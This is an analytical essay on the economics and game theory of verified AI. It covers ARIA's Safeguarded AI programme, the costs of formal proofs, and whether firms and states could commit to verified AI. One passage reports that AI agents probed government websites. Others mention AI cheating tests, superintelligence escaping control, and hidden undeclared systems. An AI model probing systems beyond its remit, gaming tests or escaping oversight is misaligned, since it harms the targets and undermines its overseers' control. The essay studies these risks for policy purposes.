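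The ARIA-funded research includes two ways to set minimums without a legislator choosing them. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) lets each stakeholder set their own minimum. In one of its examples, three stakeholders judge three options, which could be three grid controllers.

| Stakeholder | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Minimum | Value of a mix: 25% A, 60% B, 15% C |
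|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each controller alone is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but all three stakeholders accept the mix. In Choo and colleagues' method, stakeholders only have to say whether they accept each proposed mix. The method either finds a mix that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. If none exists, more negotiation won't help, and the developers need better options. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), also funded by ARIA, looks instead for mixes that minimise people's combined shortfall.

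Choo and colleagues deliberately leave strategic reporting out of their model, but each stakeholder's veto gives them a reason to overstate their minimum. If stakeholder 1 needs 0.6 but claims to need 0.66, acceptable mixes still exist, and all of them give stakeholder 1 at least 0.66. If stakeholder 1 claims to need 0.7, the method will find no acceptable mix, even though one exists under the true minimums.

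*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the project that Brill leads, proposes giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Suppose 100 residents vote on ten specifications, one of which lets the operator cut off a district of 25 people every evening. Under majority approval, the other 75 could pass it. Under the simplest version of the veto, the 25 can block any option that they all disapprove of and all rank among the worst two.

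Dong and colleagues prefer a version in which the minority's power also depends on how many people approve of the option. The district could then block any of its worst three options if all other residents approved of it, and any of its worst four if only 50 did. No option could pass without approval from at least half the voters.

They tested these rules on five datasets. In 50 of 319 cases about AI answers to ethical questions, and in 37 of 60 about who should receive a donated kidney, majority approval let through options that a minority could have blocked under the simple veto. In all 60 kidney cases, the simple veto let through options that fewer than half of the voters approved. Their preferred version avoided both problems throughout.

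Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful. But under their rules, voters can't help block an option they say they approve of, so a resident who finds a specification acceptable has a reason to say they don't approve of it.

Whoever writes the list of options can also weaken the veto. If the developer adds ten dreadful specifications to the original ten, the district can block its worst four of the twenty under the simple veto. All four are ones the developer added, so the two specifications the district could have blocked before now stay on the list.

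## Can game theory show that verified AI will pay?

Once the parties agree on a blackout limit, a developer still has to decide whether proving that its controller meets the limit is worth the money. Game theory can't settle this alone. The models so far assume a cost for safety and a loss of performance. Dalrymple assumed that safe design would earn 16.9% of what mainstream AI earns, and Han and colleagues assumed that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. Game theorists can calculate the equilibria that follow from such numbers, but the numbers have to come from engineering, accounting and law.

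### When is a proof worth its cost?

A developer gains by verifying if

avoided losses + price premium > proof costs + lost performance

The avoided losses equal the reduction in the yearly risk of failure multiplied by what a failure would cost the developer. The price premium is the extra amount buyers pay for a verified product. Lost performance is the profit the developer gives up because the verified version is slower, narrower in scope or released later.

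Suppose proofs for a grid controller cost £3m a year, the performance lost to verification costs another £2m a year, and buyers pay no premium. Verification reduces the yearly risk of a serious failure from 2% to 0.2%. If a failure costs the firm £100m, verification saves it an expected 0.018 × £100m = £1.8m a year, which is less than the £5m cost, so the firm declines. If a failure costs society £500m and the firm must bear all of it, verification saves the firm £9m a year and it adopts verification. The firm breaks even if a failure costs it about £278m.

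In both cases, the same technology brings society a benefit of £9m a year for a cost of £5m. The cases differ in how much of the harm the firm has to pay for.

Suppose two such firms compete, and £1.5m of the cost of lost performance is profit from customers who switch to a rival that skips verification. The table shows how much a firm gains or loses each year, in millions of pounds, compared with when both skip verification.

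| Loss the firm bears if it fails | Verifies alone | Both verify | Skips while the rival verifies | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | −3.2 | −1.7 | 1.5 | Deadlock |
| £250m | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| £500m | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | Both verify |

Game theory is useful because it shows that a rule binding both firms would help them at £250m, hurt them at £100m and be unnecessary at £500m. But we can't use it to determine which row describes a real market.

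### Liability, insurance and subsidy

Liability law can make the firm pay for harm to others. In the example, the firm already loses £100m in a failure, and households and businesses lose the other £400m. If courts make the firm pay that £400m with probability *q*, verification saves it £1.8m + £7.2m × *q* on average. This exceeds the £5m cost of verification only if *q* is above about 44%, which may be hard to achieve when several companies' equipment contributed to a blackout. Liability also fails if the firm can't pay the damages. A firm with £150m in assets can't lose more than that, so verification saves it at most £2.7m on average, and it chooses not to verify.

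Compulsory insurance can solve this problem, because the firm pays before anything goes wrong. An insurer covering the full £500m would expect claims of about £10m a year from an unverified controller and £1m from a verified one. If it passes on the £9m difference as a discount, the firm verifies. But if the insurer can't judge certificates and charges every firm the same, verification saves the firm nothing, and insurance removes the incentive that liability created. The discount exceeds £5m only if the insurer believes that the proof reduces the yearly risk by more than one percentage point, so the insurer needs people who can assess the world model.

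A subsidy doesn't depend on courts or insurers. The firm that bears only £100m would verify for a subsidy of just over £3.2m a year. But firms that would have verified anyway also collect the subsidy, unless the government can identify them.

A subsidy that covers only the proofs would not persuade this firm, because it would still lose £2m in performance to save £1.8m. A research programme that makes proofs cheaper may therefore fail to change a firm's decision unless verified systems also perform well or the firm bears more of the harm.

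### What did proofs cost before AI?

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access). In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) report that building it took 2.2 person-years and proving that the code met its specification took 20.5, for a total of $362 per line of code. About nine person-years of the proof effort went into general tools and methods, so they estimated that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years, including the proof, at $127 per line. That effort is about twice their estimate for an ordinary, unverified kernel of the same size.

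Their later proofs about optimisation, security and the compiled program bring the proof effort to 27 person-years, the figure Ammann also uses. She puts CompCert, a verified C compiler, at six person-years. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives CompCert's size as about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for the proof that it is correct.

The seL4 project also measured lost performance. Passing a short message between programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel, about 21% more than the 188 in the fastest unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but small gains in speed often weren't worth the effort of proving everything again. An optimisation that took one day to write took two or three days to verify. Some of the lost performance therefore comes from the effort of proof, so easier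 proofs would also reduce the performance loss.

Larger systems are even harder to verify. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, cites evidence that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the effort, while ten separate small ones would take only ten times as much. The designers therefore split their system into simple modules with narrow connections between them. A grid may be harder to divide, because a failed line in one region changes the flow of power in others.

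### How much cheaper has AI made proofs?

A 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites tested off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 formal specifications. For each specification, the models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language that automates much of the proof), 44% in Verus (a tool for the Rust language), and 27% in Lean.

By September 2026, AI agents had helped verify a whole operating-system kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small kernel written for teaching. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions and also rented several cloud computers. The agents ran for 2,153 hours.

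Those subscriptions were only part of the cost. The researchers also wrote 6,058 prompts, which would be about 500 hours of expert work if each took five minutes. The flat-rate subscriptions may also understate the cost of computing. At the pay-as-you-go price given in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), the text the agents produced would alone have cost about $5,900, and they read far more than they produced. Even so, the total is probably far below what seL4 cost, although the two projects proved different things about different kernels.

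Finishing a proof can be much harder than getting most of the way. In *Vero* (2026), a test of whether agents can verify whole software repositories, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tripled the cost and increased the share of specifications it satisfied from 65% to 87%. The number of repositories it completed rose 13.5-fold. That number matters more to a buyer who needs a guarantee than the share of specifications satisfied, because an attacker can use whatever remains unproved.

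Runs that didn't finish also cost more than runs that did. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) includes a similar case, where one model used more computing as its effort setting rose but never found the proof. Developers must therefore budget for failed attempts too. If an attempt costs £1m and has a one-in-four chance of success, a proof costs £4m on average.

Human work is shifting from proofs to specifications. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, agents translated two written proofs into machine-checked ones for about $140 each, and human reviewers mainly checked whether the definitions and theorems meant the same as the originals. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested models on real software issues. When the researchers supplied a specification, requiring a proof as well changed the amount of text the model processed by less than 6%.

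AI can write specifications too. *SpecAgent* (2026) produced them for an average of $0.62 a program and contrasts its costs with the five months people spent specifying and verifying one parser. The parser wasn't typical of the programs in its tests, so this comparison probably overstates the saving. *Specula* (2026) wrote specifications for 48 systems and checked them at a median cost of $57 each, but it searched models of the systems for errors rather than proving the code correct. Donaldson warns that specifications still need careful review and testing.

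These results mostly concern ordinary software, and often the easier kinds. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that the usual proof benchmarks consist almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time, while real systems often run many tasks that share memory. Donaldson doubts that AI will remove the basic limits on automatic methods that search a system's possible states, because a clever model can't reduce the number of states. None of the results shows what it would cost to prove that a neural network will keep a real grid stable.

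The £3m in the example is at least a realistic budget for an ambitious project. Ammann's cybersecurity call offers each team, typically two to four people, £2.5m to £3.5m for 10 to 15 months, including up to about £200,000 for computing every eight weeks. This money funds research, so routine verification may eventually cost much less.

### Why did ARIA change its plans?

ARIA had planned to give £18m to a single organisation to develop the AI that would find proofs and build guaranteed systems. It stopped the selection close to the application deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that companies would soon supply many of the capabilities the programme needed "by default", and that ARIA would more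 likely than not have rejected every applicant anyway.

The later results on software proofs support that judgement. But ARIA also cancelled the next round of its work on physical systems such as energy networks, and that work would have tested the economic case more directly. According to the website Funds for Companies, which reposted an earlier call, the call aimed to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. Ammann explains that the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general access through a chatbot, but that companies had since made high-risk AI openly available. Existing projects will finish, and ARIA may extend a few of them.

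Cybersecurity came next, partly because the need was urgent and partly because results would come sooner. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

Cheaper proofs should make verified systems more profitable, which would raise α0, the share of mainstream AI's earnings that safe design would earn during the restriction. They should also bring strong defences sooner, which would shorten *T*, the length of the restriction. However, both numbers also depend on what other AI is doing.

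For example, suppose better models raise the yearly earnings of verified AI from £1bn to £3bn, and those of mainstream AI from £10bn to £60bn. α0 then falls from 10% to 5%, even though verified AI earns three times as much. The effect on *T* is similarly uncertain, because the models that write proofs also help attackers. Ammann mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. If attacks improve as fast as defences, the world may not become safe enough to lift the restriction any sooner. ARIA's decision shows what its directors expected from frontier models, but they haven't published new estimates of α0 or *T*.

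### How much of the world can a proof cover?

In the example, verification is assumed to cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.2%. The actual reduction depends on what share of failures happen in ways the world model describes. Suppose a proof prevents nine-tenths of those failures and none of the others. If the model describes the causes of only half the risk, the total falls to 1.1% instead of 0.2%. Even a firm that bears the full £500m loss then saves only £4.5m a year, which is less than the proof costs, so it declines to verify. The proof is worth its cost only if the model covers more than about 56% of the risk.

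Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that models can capture enough of the physical world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that a proof gives certainty about symbols, while its relevance to the physical world depends on how closely the symbols match it. He doubts that anyone could model a very complex system, such as the human body, in enough detail or collect the data the model would need. He expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods at best.

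Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can allow a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. This is a good answer to the objection that a model needs perfect detail, but a controller that must be safe under every plausible pattern of demand has to keep more power in reserve. In the example, if this caution raises the cost of lost performance from £2m to more than £6m, verification no longer pays even under full liability. The range can also omit possibilities nobody thought of.

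Ammann proposes checking, while the system runs, whether its observations still fit the model. On the grid, an unexpected pattern of demand could trigger a switch to the simpler backup. This would catch many outdated models, if the warning came early enough for the backup to act.

Ammann's move to cybersecurity partly avoids the dispute. She argues that an attacker who can only send data to a computer has a limited set of routes, and that engineers can in principle describe them all. The American defence research agency DARPA gave this claim some support by protecting vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, with verified software that withstood intensive attacks by professional testers.

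But even software proofs have gaps. Klein and colleagues write that their confidentiality theorem for seL4 is "not an iron-clad statement of security". It covers little about timing, so a program might still obtain secrets by measuring how long operations take. It would also miss a hidden hardware feature that the kernel never uses. They argue that reviewers can use the written assumptions to see where to look for such problems.

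Many attacks also don't depend on faulty code. Ammann's argument excludes those that rely on deceiving staff, bad configuration or tampered supplies, and she estimates that the attacks it covers cause 30–40% of the losses. If the firm in the example faced the same mix of risks, a proof would save it at most £3.6m a year under full liability, which is less than the £5m the proof costs.

What a proof guarantees also depends on which part of an AI system it covers. Donaldson and his collaborators have ARIA funding to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Their task has an unusually clear specification, because a model's next word is a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof could show that the software computes this function correctly and keeps each customer's data separate, but not that the model's answer is safe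 to follow.

Dickson's objection is therefore strongest where safety depends on biology or on how people behave, and weakest for the software around an AI system. A power grid is in between, since engineers have good equations for voltage but not for what millions of customers will do. ARIA's call includes a team that attacks each verified component every eight weeks. Counting the successful attacks that come from outside the stated assumptions would give an early estimate of the share that proofs can cover, at least for software.

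### Who will pay for the tools?

Once someone has written a good proof tool or a model of the national grid, every developer can use it for verification, including those who paid nothing. Economists call such a resource a public good, and each firm would rather others paid for it.

Suppose a tool costs £6m and would save each of five developers £2m. No developer would build it alone, but if they all shared the cost, each would pay £1.2m and gain £0.8m. If one refuses, the other four can still gain by paying £1.5m each, and the one that refused saves the full £2m without paying. If a second refuses, the remaining three would pay £2m each and gain nothing, so they have no reason to build it.

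An all-or-nothing pledge can help. Each developer promises £1.2m and gets its money back unless all five pay. A developer that refuses then loses the tool, so each does better by paying if the others pay. This works only if each developer believes that the other four would abandon the project if it refused, even though those four could still gain by going ahead without it.

Governments can avoid the problem by paying for the tools themselves, as ARIA does. Ammann makes the programme's tools open-source or permissively licensed by default, while teams that build applications may keep some of their work proprietary. She puts the global value of a robust defence against purely technical cyberattacks at a trillion pounds a year or more. That estimate is based on a rough projection of cybercrime costs, and most of the benefit would go to people who never paid for a proof, so it is a poor guide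 to what a developer could earn.

AI companies have a private reason to contribute. ARIA expects them to use its tools for training, because a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests. They could therefore fund better proof search, but they have much less reason to keep a model of Britain's grid up to date. Ammann lists the maintenance of the open tools after the programme ends in 2027 among her unanswered questions.

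## Can rival companies and states commit to verified AI?

The players in Dalrymple's model choose only once, so neither can punish the other for breaking an agreement. Real companies release new systems every few months, and states deal with each other for decades. A player who cheats today may therefore lose the benefits of cooperation later.

### When does the threat of retaliation work?

Suppose two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. In each period, both get 3 if both verify. If only one skips verification, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Each developer verifies until the other skips, then skips forever. Once cooperation collapses, each gets 1 per period.

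Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Verifying forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Cheating is worth 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Verifying is at least as good as cheating if δ is 0.5 or more. If the rival takes two periods to notice, the cheater gets the payoff of 5 twice, and cooperation holds only if δ² is at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. In general, if detection takes *k* periods, δ^*k* must be at least 0.5.

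At Dalrymple's discount rate of 5.33% a year, a payoff loses half its value in about 13 years, so a rival could take that long to notice and the threat would still work. At 15% a year, the limit is about five years. These limits are generous because they assume that the game is certain to continue. If each year brings a 30% chance that some outside event, such as a third company's breakthrough, makes the agreement worthless, the 13-year limit falls to about 20 months.

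Retaliation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because it is also an equilibrium for both developers to always skip verification. In effect, the repeated game is a stag hunt between two strategies, "verify until the other skips" and "always skip". The table shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will follow the first strategy for doing the same to be worthwhile, assuming δ is 0.8.

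| Periods before a rival notices cheating | Required trust |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | No amount is enough |

Retaliation can also start by mistake. If monitors wrongly report a violation in 5% of years, an agreement under this rule has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. An agreement could survive such errors under a milder rule, such as both sides skipping verification for two periods after a violation and then resuming it. A cheater would then gain 2 at once and lose 2 in each of the next two periods. With a δ of 0.8, those losses are worth 2.88 today, so cheating still brings a net loss.

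### What if one defection decides the race?

The threat of retaliation can't deter a developer if cheating would make it immune to retaliation. Suppose cheating once gives a developer a decisive lead, so that it gets 5 in every period from then on, whatever its rival does. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − δ), which is always more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating. More patient players are no less tempted, because they also value a permanent lead more.

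The result is less stark if cheating is not certain to succeed. Let *w* be the probability that one period of cheating produces a decisive lead, and suppose cooperation otherwise collapses as before. Cooperation then requires δ(1 − *w*) to be at least 0.5. If *w* is 20%, δ must be at least 0.625. If *w* is 50% or more, no player is patient enough to cooperate. If the payoff from dominance were 9 per period instead of 5, cooperation would become impossible once *w* reached 25%.

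Much therefore depends on whether AI can produce a sudden leap in power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast. With slower growth, other states could keep up or intervene. Negotiators could try to keep each step small so that a cheat would gain less before anyone noticed, for example by capping the computing power used to train a system and raising the cap a little each year.

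As in Dalrymple's model, a decisive lead is less tempting if the system that provides it is dangerous. If that system has an even chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with 0, the cheat's average falls from 5 per period to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from cooperation.

### What can a proof certificate tell a rival?

Members of an agreement on verified AI would need to know whether each declared system meets its specification, and whether anyone is running an undeclared system. Proof certificates help only with declared systems.

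A certificate has to be portable to be useful abroad. Ammann's examples of portability are a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case and one team building on another team's verified component. Two states would have to accept the same checker, specification and world model. Open tools can settle the choice of checker, which is partly why Dalrymple wanted them. But if an American certificate assumes that attackers can't reach a certain part of the grid, Chinese reviewers would have to decide whether they believe that assumption.

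They would also want to see the controller, which the Americans might refuse to show. The zero-knowledge proofs mentioned in the first section could help. For example, Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. She can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they don't, she has to guess, and she would get 20 right in a row only about once in a million attempts.

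Two states could apply the same idea to a grid controller:

1. They agree on a specification, a world model and a checking program.
2. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint, which commits it to one controller without revealing that controller.
3. The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that it has a controller with this fingerprint and a certificate that the checking program accepts.
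4. The other state checks the zero-knowledge proof. It learns that the controller meets the specification, but not how the controller works.

Producing the zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than running the check. The states must also be willing to share the world model, even though it could help an attacker. The developer could hide the model too, but then the other state couldn't judge whether it was realistic.

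The fingerprint only identifies a file. The other state still needs evidence that the power station is running that file. Ammann mentions confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip runs a program and signs a record of what it ran. But a state would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which might be based in the rival state.

### How could anyone find an undeclared system?

To find undeclared systems, inspectors need evidence about buildings, chips and people.

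*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to find hidden data centres. Satellites and aircraft can photograph suspect sites, including in infrared, and inspectors can then visit them. Suppliers' records can show who is buying the specialised parts a data centre needs besides chips. Inspectors can check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and cameras can show whether anyone tampers with chips or removes them. If a state splits its work among many small sites, whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it.

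These methods can be useful together even if each one often fails. Suppose three independent methods have a 30%, 25% and 20% chance of exposing a secret project in a given year. Together they have a 58% chance of exposing it within one year and a 93% chance within three. If better AI shortens such projects, the same monitoring will catch fewer of them.

Cooperation in the repeated game can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. If a rival catches cheating with probability *p* in each period, cooperation holds when *p* is at least (1 − δ)/δ, or 25% when δ is 0.8. This assumes that a cheater can't win outright before being caught.

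Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about detection because a superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If both are right, hardware monitoring can work for a while, and the parties to an agreement would have to use that time to build other safeguards.

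Arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal so much that they threaten the inspected state's security. Katzke and Futerman take this explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centres away from military sites, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. It also suggests keeping them separate from other computing, because measuring a building's electricity use doesn't show which programs are using the electricity.

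Katzke and Futerman add that arms control works best when the military and civilian uses of a technology are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't integrated into the economy. They think a ban on superintelligence could meet those conditions but control of AI in general could not.

An agreement on verified AI would probably be closer to the hard case. States could keep powerful AI and use it under guarantees, so a huge data centre would not be evidence of cheating. A state could run one copy of a model behind a gatekeeper and a second copy without one, and the two would look the same from outside because they would use the same chips and the same amount of power. Chips that refused to run any program without an approved fingerprint might solve this, but both states would have to trust those chips and keep track of all other chips.

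### Which game are the states in?

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which China would gain by going ahead if the United States held back. Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states act rationally to survive, but reach the opposite conclusion. A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy might attack American data centres first. A system able to defeat a superpower could also destroy its owner if it escaped control, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

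In the paper's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. This supports the paper's claim that verification could be "far from perfect".

However, in another example in the same paper, a state needs much more trust in its rival to hold back. In this example, the United States believes that building superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would build it. The United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. If the risks of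 war and a domestic takeover raised the total danger of building superintelligence to 50%, it would need only 50% confidence. Their argument that imperfect verification is enough therefore depends on racing being very dangerous even for a state that races alone.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), the type of game depends on circumstances. Each of two states either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe for both. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe subtracts *C* from each state's payoff. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows what two equally advanced states do.

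| Situation | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker under this model because they treat loss of control and domination by a rival as equally bad, which makes *C* zero in a winner-takes-all race. Both states would then race even at a 15% risk of catastrophe. With low uncertainty, a joint pause would become stable only at a risk of about 50%. Their argument therefore works only if the danger of war or a domestic takeover is large, or if states regard extinction as much worse than defeat.

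A lead also affects when each state pauses. Suppose uncertainty is low, the winner takes all, and one state is far enough ahead to win 82% of the time when both make the same choice. The leader should pause whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 2.6, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.2. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

RAND researchers have also combined the two views. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) does so in a model that includes earnings along the way and beliefs about costs and timing, according to Roussel and colleagues. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks that accumulate as AI advances could create the conditions for cooperation.

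Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see catastrophe as worse than they used to. They cite public letters by researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. These show growing concern, but *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, and pollsters hardly ever ask about that. Rendall and colleagues also describe the Trump administration moving in the other direction, citing the danger of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI.

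Rendall and colleagues doubt that there is a race. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no public sign of a Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first. As a possible counterexample, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive plans to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. But a company's plans don't necessarily reveal its government's. If the states are in a stag hunt, a mistaken belief that China is racing could cause the race that Americans fear.

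Most of this debate is about stopping superintelligence, while an agreement on verified AI would let states continue development under guarantees. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding an option like this to their model and expect it to be the best choice only in very specific circumstances, but they haven't tested that.

### Do the events of 2026 fit the models?

**ARIA's verdict.** In May, Ammann judged in a single sentence, without giving evidence, that timely international consensus had become less likely. The ARIA interview she cites for the programme's changes covers the speed of AI progress but not relations between states. Her judgement is equally consistent with a stag hunt stuck in its worse equilibrium, a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. It doesn't refute Dalrymple's model, because the programme had not yet produced the demonstration that was supposed to change people's minds. Faster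 AI progress could plausibly explain her pessimism, because in a repeated game it leaves less time to build trust and lets a cheat gain more before anyone notices.

ARIA turned to making society more resilient, which a country can do without an agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar course for the United States, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Resilience could make cooperation easier by protecting a player who is the only one to choose safety. In Dalrymple's main example, raising that player's payoff from 0.08 to 0.18 would reduce the required trust from 57% to 39%. But if better defences also cut the accident risk of mainstream AI from 50% to 30%, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each player would have more reason to race even though people would be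 safer.

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a leader can pause but evenly matched rivals race. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma fits less well, because in that game a lead would not make a company willing to pause. The change also illustrates Katzke and Futerman's argument that states lose some credibility when they break a public promise, but too little to hold them to it when the stakes are high enough.

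On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of development and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. One company moved and another followed, as in a leader-follower stag hunt. However, admitting evaluators need not slow a company down, so this was a weak test of whether rivals would match a sacrifice. Evaluators could still make a later agreement on pace more credible, because they would notice cheating sooner.

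Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites, the Associated Press reported. Dalrymple's model can't easily explain why a player would stop alone. The pause makes more sense if companies especially want to avoid causing a disaster themselves, a motive his model leaves out, or if a short pause has little downside. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so it had not committed to staying behind its rivals.

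On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit. It could help in a stag hunt, because each company would learn what the others intend to do, but it would change nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. We can't infer from the signatures which game the companies are in, because a company that planned to cheat would also have signed.

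On 25 September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reports that the next exchange is due by November. Talks like these are useful in a stag hunt, but the incident channel is weak evidence that either state would slow down, because two states that intended to keep racing would also want one to avoid starting a war by mistake.

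None of these commitments, as reported, requires a formal proof. If the companies give auditors real access, the accord could provide evidence about how quickly outsiders notice a broken promise. An agreement on verified AI would also need that evidence.

### Who decides inside a state or a company?

All these models treat a state or a company as one player with stable preferences. But the person who makes a commitment may leave before it is tested, and their colleagues may have wanted something else all along.

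Elections shorten a government's planning horizon. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of losing office every four years and cares only about its time in power. At a discount rate of 5.33%, the longest detection delay that still sustains cooperation falls from about 13 years to about three. The other side must also consider that the next government might abandon the agreement. Roussel and colleagues note that a party trying to keep power may make short-term choices that conflict with its country's long-term interests.

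Lobbyists can change what a government believes about its rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that much of the pressure to race China comes from the technology industry. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain from a more competitive policy. In a stag hunt, such a campaign could start a race by convincing each government that the other won't cooperate, even if no one's true payoffs have changed.

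Divided governments can also behave in ways that no single player would. Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently. It may also mean that officials who want to stay ahead of China are competing with others who want the sales.

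Inside a company, a safety team may want to finish a proof while the sales team wants to release the product. A new chief executive or an investor's deadline could settle the dispute even if no competitor had acted. Some people may also gain from a race that harms their country. If Katzke and Futerman are right that superintelligence would give its controllers enormous power at home, those controllers might want to build it even when an agreement would be better for the country as a whole.

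But internal disagreement also makes cheating harder to hide, because employees who object to it may report it. Whistleblowers are one of the few ways to find a secret project spread over many small sites, so governments that want a verifiable agreement have a reason to protect employees who report violations, including violations by their own side.

Public opinion in the United States favours caution. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly, although an AI agent found that figure for the author. Neither poll shows that the issue would affect how people vote.

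Voters could make a promise harder to break by punishing leaders who break it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a leader would keep the agreement if the public support lost by breaking it were worth more than 2 points. Voters would first have to learn about the violation, which may be secret. China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, so American negotiators couldn't count on the same pressure there.
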